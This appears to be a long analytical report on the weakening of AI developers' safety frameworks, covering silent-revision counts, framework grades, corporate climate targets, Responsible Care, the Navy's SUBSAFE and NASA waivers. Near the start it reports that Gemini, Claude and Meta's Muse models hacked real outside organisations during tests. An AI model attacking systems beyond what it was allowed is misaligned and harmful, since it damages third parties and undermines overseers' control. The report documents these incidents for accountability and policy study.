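In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. So frameworks have grown in some areas and shrunk in others. According to KTVU, Google admitted in September that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed the attacks only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The delay doesn't prove that Google breached its framework, but outsiders can't judge compliance if they learn of such events four months late.

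Google also showed no sign of slowing down in the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. More releases make it harder for Google's rivals to show restraint, but they don't mean weaker safeguards.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed the date and published the final version in August. A late policy isn't erosion, because there was no standard in force to erode, but xAI had broken one of the easiest promises a developer can make.

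### The argument over Anthropic's record

Two of the nine criticisms in Nathan Calvin's October 2026 list, which thezvi reproduced with Amodei's reply, concern frameworks. One is about version 3.0, and the other is about the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's law. Calvin called the compliance framework weaker than the main policy and said that it contained nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. If he is right, the weaker framework may be the only one that a regulator, or anyone else, can enforce.

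Calvin also criticised Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organisations during tests. Anthropic had found three of these itself after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and disclosed them in July. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals in the model, but Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when its Muse model hacked a company. The explanation may be accurate, but it places the blame on circumstances, as many of the excuses in Kaptein and van Helvoort's collection do, and does not explain why the model attacked a real organisation once it could.

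In thezvi's summary of his long reply, Amodei described the first four items, which concern chips, computing power and automated research, as ordinary business. He defended the two framework changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, a remark about the need to be in first place, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that Anthropic would revise the section on state law.

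Amodei's main defence was his own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's list. The most relevant was the delay to Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't offer them to the general public until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, a limited group of partners used them to strengthen their defences. Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Anthropic made this substantial sacrifice in the months after it gave up its formal promise to pause, so a company can evidently become more cautious in practice while its written commitments become weaker.

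As an answer to Calvin, though, the list is an example of the ledger rationalisation, which uses good conduct elsewhere to excuse an exception. The list is a fair way to judge whether Anthropic is a responsible company overall, but it can't show that dropping the pause commitment was justified, just as Calder's two delayed launches couldn't show that its new model was safe.

The dispute grew as Anthropic prepared to go public. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories. They accused Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges, lobbying for rules that suited it, and racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic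 is not a safe AI company* lists among the signatories two Nobel laureates, Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. It adds that the campaign was backed both by people who want to slow AI down and by people who want to speed it up.

The first charge is accurate about the pause commitment, which Anthropic removed. The company's share prospectus supports part of the third. In it, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible advantage. The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York, while Amodei says that it argued for a stronger version of the Californian law than the one that passed. The two claims might concern different bills or drafts, and only the correspondence with lawmakers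 would settle the question.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced three measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

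The questions that help identify erosion also apply when a company tightens its rules. Amodei's stated reason was a higher standard of safety. He also wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successor. This second reason concerns the risk, and METR's finding a few weeks earlier gave it some independent support.

The decision also came before the loudest criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights. The MisAnthropic Statement therefore can't have caused the delay, though it may have influenced how prominently Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk before presenting it to the public as leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day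 of the announcement. This may mean investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

Six weeks of security work and the transfer of more than 100 people could add a lot of protection. The 14-day wait is a much smaller step. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait also exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, contains none of the three measures, so Anthropic could end any of them without amending the policy.

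Amodei's essay also says that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles the promise Anthropic deleted in February. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. The old policy at least named capabilities and safeguards that someone could check.

Outsiders can't verify most of the announcement. They never saw the original November date and may not see the training start. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could confirm the dates and watch how staff apply the exemption for safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give such evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi thinks neither has fully kept the promise, partly because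 full access would expose valuable trade secrets.

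## How often published commitments weaken or lapse

Some revisions to Anthropic's policy loosened it and others tightened it, so critics and defenders can both cite accurate examples. Finding out which kind of change is more common requires counting every developer's changes by the same rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the first systematic attempt at such a count. Other researchers have graded the frameworks, and studies of climate targets and chemical companies give a rough idea of what happens to voluntary promises elsewhere.

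### Tracing each commitment

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that published a framework after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu also collected what each developer published about each revision, such as a changelog, announcement or redline. The texts include nine files that developers replaced without changing the version number. In one of these replacements, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

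Five of the twelve developers have never issued a second version. The other seven have made nineteen numbered or dated revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve of these. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions. Four of those five are among the revisions Zhu left out, and Zhu traced the fifth separately.

Zhu counts individual commitments, from those as firm as "must" to those as loose as "may". Zhu looks for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. New commitments count as additions. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they must act, what they must disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength is not a material change.

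Zhu then classifies the change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent.

Suppose Calder cuts its outside test from thirty days to ten, changes "we have fixed every serious flaw" to "we aim to fix serious flaws", and adds a promise to monitor biology-related use. Its changelog reads: "Revised the length of outside testing. Added monitoring." Calder has announced the monitoring but only partially announced the shorter test, since a reader can't tell whether the test got longer or shorter. The weaker promise about repairs is a silent change because the changelog doesn't mention it.

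The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number that are partially announced, then:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Calder's strict rate is 2/3 and its lenient rate is 1/3, so the strict rate includes some changes that a careful reader could find by following a hint in the changelog.

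### Anthropic's largest revision

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 is the largest revision in the collection. Zhu found 69 commitments in the old version. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26, which brings the total to 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of these, partially announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 67% (58/86). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 31% (27/86).

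Anthropic clearly announced the end of its unilateral pause, the change that attracted most of the criticism. It only partly announced the change to its schedule for full safety assessments. The old policy called for an assessment when a model had become notably better on tests in risky areas, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic described the new Risk Reports and how often they would appear, but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger. It made other changes without announcing them, including dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moving plans for independent security audits into a separate compliance document, in softer terms.

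Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words, mostly about why it was changing the policy. Across the eight revisions with a published account, the strict rate had little relation to the account's length. It tended to be lower when the developer listed more separate items, though with so few revisions that could be chance.

Zhu traced the redline for the next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which had only five material changes. The redline marked all five, but on the strict reading Anthropic's written summaries did not identify two of them. Even a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and it doesn't always make clear whether a commitment has become stronger or weaker.

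### The overall pattern

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
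| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

When developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. In nine of the twelve revisions, these changes outnumbered strengthenings. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

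In the eight revisions for which developers published an account of the changes, they clearly announced 140 of 392 material changes, partially announced 134 and didn't identify 118. The rate of silent changes is therefore 64% on the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 30% on the lenient measure, which doesn't. These figures leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

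Several developers have replaced figures with general criteria or lengthened the time between reviews. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its rate in 2020–2024. In the next version it dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", though it described the definitions as sharper in its announcement. xAI had set a limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test, then replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without stating that the discussions could become less frequent.

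On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, compared with 33% and 30% on the lenient reading. Developers left out weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. These are too few revisions to judge the law, but they show no sign so far that requiring justifications has made changes easier to identify.

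### The revision that tightened

Google DeepMind's framework became stronger overall between version 3.0 and version 3.1, released in April 2026. The company strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven, so only 38% of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings. The strict silent rate, 48%, was the lowest of the eight revisions. The previous revision, seven months earlier, had weakened the framework, so a framework can become stronger after an earlier revision weakens it.

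But none of the six weakenings in this revision was clearly announced, compared with eight of the ten strengthenings. Without this revision, the overall gap between weakenings and strengthenings on the strict reading would shrink from 18 percentage points to about 9. Zhu points out that weakenings were made silently more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. But some of those revisions had only two or four strengthenings to compare against, so the difference is plausible but not firmly established.

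### How far to trust the counts

The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments, so it would be wrong to say that 75% of all changes were weakenings. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If each addition counts as a gain, there were about 250 gains and 230 losses. That doesn't mean the frameworks became safer, because a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for losing a promise to pause.

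Zhu counts changes without weighing their importance. The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally counts as much as Microsoft's less frequent discussions. Measuring how much protection the public has lost would require weighing each change, and experts would disagree about the weights. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening when it makes a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Leaving out these mixed cases would reduce the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings would reduce it to about 58%.

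Splitting the text into small commitments also makes unannounced changes look more common, because developers tend to describe changes by theme. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for whole sections, counting a section as announced if the developer clearly announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The coding is a more serious weakness. Zhu designed the rules, worked with a Claude model on the first round of coding and then settled the disputed cases. Zhu checked the results with other runs and other Claude models, but no second person coded the texts independently. The models' codes matched closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker, but much less on how clearly the developer had announced the change. In one check on that second question, agreement with Zhu's final codes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.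 During these checks, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The lenient figure is therefore a rough estimate. Anthropic also makes Claude, and its two traced revisions contributed 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that the models' codes favoured Anthropic, but human coders would remove the doubt, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

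Even if Zhu classified every change correctly, the results wouldn't show that the frameworks had eroded, because Zhu didn't assess the developers' reasons. If the first drafts were very cautious, 75% of changes could be weakenings even if developers were only responding honestly to what they had learned. Zhu also studied only published text, and a company can continue a safety practice after deleting its promise to do so.

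### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for why developers' accounts leave so much out. The first is Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which no part of an organisation can see all of its departures from the rules. The staff who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make but may not notice others made when colleagues redrafted the document. That fits the large number of partial announcements, where the developer names a theme but leaves out the individual commitments. But if people were only failing to notice changes, they should miss strengthenings as often as weakenings.

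The second explanation is decoupling, a lasting gap between the formal policy an organisation displays and what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, and that following all of them would often interfere with the work. An organisation can avoid this conflict by displaying the rules and letting staff work differently. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson argued that organisations facing conflicting demands may satisfy some people with words and others with actions. For example, Calder might keep the thirty-day rule on its website to satisfy regulators while testing its models for ten days to satisfy customers.

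An organisation that wants to look responsible has reason to be clear about the promises it adds and vague about those it loosens. Zhu therefore thinks decoupling fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings better than structural secrecy does. The Microsoft example supports this, since whoever wrote "adjusting the update cadence" evidently knew that the cadence had changed. Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to hide the changes, and suggests that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about new measures.

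If weakenings tend to be smaller edits, such as dropping one item from a list, companies could omit them from changelogs because they look trivial, rather than to hide them. Companies have also announced some of their most damaging changes. Anthropic explained at length why it ended its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Meta stated plainly in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A company that only wanted to look good would probably have described these changes less clearly.

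More fundamentally, Zhu compared texts with other texts, so the comparison can't measure decoupling, which is the gap between text and conduct. A company that ignored its framework completely would have little reason to amend it, and its silent revision rate would be zero. Frequent loosening may even mean that staff take the text seriously and don't want to breach it. To find decoupling at Calder, a researcher would have to compare the thirty-day rule with the dates on the outside team's invoices.

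### Other assessments of the frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it "may" do so. The February text was a draft, so these changes are weaker evidence of erosion than changes to a finished policy would be.

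In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed a policy that was already in force. It had promised to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through further attacks on the safeguards and new analysis of threats. After the change, it said only that it might update them if it thought this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its scores as a result. They contrasted both companies with Anthropic, which had given extensive reasons for version 3.0. They also acknowledged that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practices.

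The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Each reviewer graded only the areas they had expertise in and decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

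The Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade, a B−, because the panel found it the most detailed. The grades measure the current quality of each framework, so one that has lost important promises can still score above its rivals.

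The grades are a poor measure of erosion. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower overall grade in the later one and one received a higher grade. But the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may be partly due to rounding. Its score of 2.28 was just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

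Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls. These points matter more for the grades than for the claim about pauses, because anyone can check that claim by reading the old and new policies.

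All three assessments describe weakening, but they share some of their evidence. Zhu used examples from Stelling and colleagues to calibrate the coding, and the Future of Life Institute drew on evidence and indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work. The assessments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### What happened to climate targets for 2020

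Companies have been making voluntary climate promises for longer, and many of the deadlines have already passed. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets for reducing carbon emissions by 2020. They found that 88 firms (9%) missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared. That leaves 633 firms (61%) that met theirs.

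Finnair's target is one of those that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention it. Finnair had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

Of the 408 targets that firms didn't report meeting, 78% disappeared without a reported result, and the rest were admitted failures. We can't assume that all the firms whose targets disappeared would have failed, since some may have changed their plans for other reasons or stopped reporting after a merger. But the success rate was 88% among firms that reported a result, compared with only 61% across the original group.

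Firms that missed their emissions targets faced few consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 that did, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings. But media sentiment and ratings had both improved when firms first announced their targets. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome if the firm had disclosed it.

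AI developers also gain goodwill from announcing commitments, and the law requires little of them, so they probably have the same incentive. It should be strongest where few people are watching. Newspapers in several countries covered the end of Anthropic's unilateral pause, but hardly anyone reported that Microsoft was holding its framework discussions half as often. The climate study is a poor guide to cases where a well-known company makes a dramatic change.

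The percentages for climate targets can't be applied to safety commitments. A climate target has a number and a final date, so researchers could sort the outcomes into three groups. Most safety commitments have no end date and apply only if a model crosses a threshold, and until that happens they can't be judged met or missed. The 61% success rate is also hard to interpret, because firms chose their own targets and some may have chosen easy ones.

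### Responsible Care

Commitments can also stay in place without improving conduct as hoped, as happened in the American chemical industry. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when public distrust of the industry was high after a 1984 gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes on the environment, health and safety, but in the programme's early years the association did not expel members for breaking them.

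King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two predictions about chemical companies that joined a self-regulation programme. The first was that members would absorb the group's values and become cleaner. The second was that some would take advantage of the lack of enforcement, joining for the reputation and doing little. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the American government, rather than relying on the programme's own claims. They found no evidence that members had improved faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. They concluded that it is difficult to keep industry self-regulation effective without explicit sanctions.

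One likely reason is adverse selection, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists among the main problems of such programmes. Heavily polluting companies gain the most from a respectable label, so they have the strongest reason to join. The programme may also have helped companies outside it, for example by spreading better methods through the industry, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that benefit. Lenox said that the industry as a whole had become cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added outside verification of a mandatory security programme.

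The study suggests that judging AI developers by their published text can be misleading. Someone comparing successive versions of the chemical industry's codes could have found every promise intact and missed the lack of progress in the factories. But Responsible Care was a single code for a whole industry, so careless members could benefit from the reputation of careful ones. AI developers write their own frameworks, which makes it easier to tell which developer made which commitment. California can also fine a large developer for violating its own framework, a sanction that the chemical programme lacked.

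The bigger difference is that the government already required chemical factories to report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. To run the same test on AI developers, researchers would need comparable records for every model, such as how many days outsiders spent attacking its safeguards and how many serious flaws remained at launch. Developers publish some of this for some models, in forms they choose.

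## Arrangements that keep exceptions from spreading

The US Navy enforces its submarine safety rules much more strictly than the chemical industry enforced Responsible Care. Its SUBSAFE programme, whose basic structure dates from 1963, aims to keep submarines from flooding and to help them surface if they do. It is one of the best-known cases of a safety standard that has lasted. SUBSAFE controls who can approve an exception, what evidence they need, and whether anyone restores the standard afterwards. It offers less protection against a company quietly rewriting its own public promise, a problem that recent AI laws try to address.

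### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the crew couldn't reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt water then shorted electrical parts and shut down the reactor. Ice probably blocked the pipes of the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

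The shipyard had already found signs of the problem. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14% were below standard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking.

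### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only a submarine's watertightness and its ability to recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, the Navy keeps books that show which structures, systems and components fall inside the SUBSAFE boundary. Reclassifying a valve quietly would be hard, because someone would have to redraw the boundary.

Inside that boundary, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", which means records such as weld forms, test results and waivers, signed by the people who did the work. It refuses certification without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". If Calder applied this rule, an experienced tester's assurance that the safeguards seemed solid would not count without the logs. Records can still mislead, because a signed form proves only that a test took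 place. The battery maker for the Boeing 787 had a record of its nail test but learned very little from the test.

The Navy also divides authority among three groups. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety requirements. A technical authority sets those requirements, and only its experts, who hold formal warrants for their subjects, can approve a waiver. A safety office runs the audits. Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence with representatives of the other two groups in the room, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official who certifies the submarine must also discuss any dissent.

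The Navy uses a procedure called re-entry control when workers open part of a certified system for repairs. The workers sign a record of the work and the standard it has to meet, and they sign again once they have restored the system. Every temporary departure from the certified condition therefore has a definite end, which NASA's decade-old waivers lacked.

Auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine after construction and major maintenance. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including shipyards, contractors and Navy headquarters. Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. The small experiments on hypocrisy slightly support reminding people why a rule exists, but nobody has measured what this training adds to the audits.

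### The loss record and the drift of the 1980s

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. In the forty years from 1963 to Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that the programme would not have prevented. The Navy had never lost a certified submarine. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* claims that no American submarine was lost in the programme's first 48 years, which overlooks *Scorpion*.

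This improvement is too large to be explained by luck. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen submarines in those forty years. Even if better technology had already halved the rate, the expected number of losses would have been about seven, and the chance of one or none about 1%. SUBSAFE's share of the improvement is much harder to estimate. The earlier period includes two world wars and some very primitive submarines, and the Navy improved its designs at the same time as it tightened its inspections. There was also no similar fleet without the programme to compare it with.

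SUBSAFE has also drifted. In 1984, the Navy ordered a full evaluation of the programme, and the following year it set up an independent safety and quality office, whose auditors found discrepancies. Several failures of SUBSAFE components added to the concern, and the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made the review more urgent. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. This is close to what Vaughan later described at NASA, and it happened in a programme designed to prevent it. But the Navy found the drift through its own reviews, before it had lost a certified submarine.

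A safety standard can last even as its rules change. The Navy changed its certification rules 37 times in the first eleven years, and it later redrew the SUBSAFE boundary because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding. These changes seem like adaptation, but Sullivan doesn't say how many of them loosened the rules. He also had reason to present the programme well, since he held technical authority for it and was testifying to a congressional committee. Still, he volunteered that staff cuts made him worry whether the Navy could keep providing enough technical support. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), a set of slides by another admiral, still listed complacency among the programme's challenges.

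### Whether a company could copy it

The Navy has some advantages that Calder lacks. It is the only customer for its submarines, and no rival can take its business while it waits for an inspection. Its people are used to military discipline, and Sullivan linked their uniform training to "a single mission or product line". Designers and senior managers often sail on a new submarine's sea trials, so they share the danger if they have approved bad work, whereas at Calder the danger would fall mostly on strangers.

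Certification based on records works best when the test closely matches the danger, as it does when engineers test a pipe joint at the pressure they know it has to withstand. Calder can't state so precisely what its safeguards have to withstand, because attackers will keep inventing new methods.

A company can still separate the people responsible for the schedule from the people who approve waivers, or keep signed records and audit them. But every part of Calder, including its technical experts, depends on income from its models, so it may be hard to make anyone inside the company as independent as the Navy's technical authority.

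### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA had begun to study SUBSAFE before it lost *Columbia*, so knowing about a good system was evidently not enough to prevent the accident. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (December 2002) described plans for a team to watch a SUBSAFE certification audit. *Columbia* broke up six weeks later. The following May, the Navy's nuclear propulsion office ran a seminar on the *Challenger* launch decision for 45 senior NASA managers.

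The *Columbia* board recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and all waivers to them, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. By 2005, NASA had given this role to experts who worked under its chief engineer and held warrants like the Navy's. By 2007, after a change of administrator, it had moved much of the authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. These departments were still separate from the programmes, but closer to them than the board had intended.

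In an early test in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because foam from small ramps on the fuel tank could still break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Neither man appealed, partly because the crew would have that shelter. The shuttle returned safely in July.

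Unlike in 1986, the person who made the final decision knew about the objections and had to answer them openly. But the objectors couldn't stop the launch, and part of Griffin's argument was about the schedule. The safe return doesn't show who was right. NASA kept a formal technical authority in its rules into the 2020s, so the separation lasted, but it was weaker than the Navy's and the chief executive could override it.

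### Designing a waiver that ends

Calder's committee could build some of the same protections into each exception. The table lists six, with the failure each one addresses and the evidence for it.

| Feature of the waiver | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A waiver outlives the knowledge it rested on | At least 1,160 of NASA's waivers had gone ten years without a review |
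| Named owner | Many people receive a warning and nobody acts | JPMorgan's breach notices |
| Condition for closing it | Each renewal becomes routine | The launch constraint that NASA waived before every flight |
| Cap on open waivers | Small risks add up unnoticed | Arithmetic, with little direct testing |
| Burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed | A lack of bad news passes for safety | *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and experiments on unwelcome test results |
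| Approval by people who don't gain | Interests distort how people read the evidence | Experiments on auditors, and the Navy's practice |

Most of this evidence shows what went wrong when a feature was missing, which is weaker than showing that adding it helps. The experiments come closest to a proper test, but they used artificial tasks.

Suppose Calder does release its model on day twelve. A well-designed waiver would name the head of testing as its owner. It would close once the outside team had finished the remaining eighteen days of testing and Calder had fixed every serious flaw, and it would expire on day thirty-five even if that work was unfinished. What happens on expiry matters most. The date gives the product team a reason to finish the tests if Calder must then withdraw the model unless the committee approves a new waiver, but it has no effect if the waiver continues until somebody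 objects.

An expiry date also limits how many waivers are open at once. If Calder grants two a month and each lasts two months, about four will be open at any time. If they never expire, there will be 48 after two years. But this works only if renewals are difficult, because a series of two-month waivers can otherwise last as long as a permanent one. The committee should judge each renewal against the original thirty days and ask for as much evidence as it did the first time.

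If an organisation caps open waivers at three, a product team that wants a fourth has to help close an old one first. People may get around the cap by bundling several exceptions into one request, or by deciding that a departure isn't an exception at all. Some rules also can't be met, such as NASA's requirement for a backup on parts that can't have one. Rewriting such a rule, with reasons, is more honest than letting permanent waivers use up the cap.

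The committee could put the burden of proof on the product team by stating, before it sees the results, what evidence would be enough, for example "less than a 5% chance of a serious flaw". Members could write down their own estimates before they discuss the request, since accountability helps most when people expect it before they form an opinion. These measures will achieve little if members' bonuses depend on the launch date.

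### What the law requires when a framework changes

Even a perfect waiver process won't help if Calder changes its framework so that it no longer needs a waiver. California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that bear on such changes, but only the Californian and European rules were in effect in December 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, and each carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

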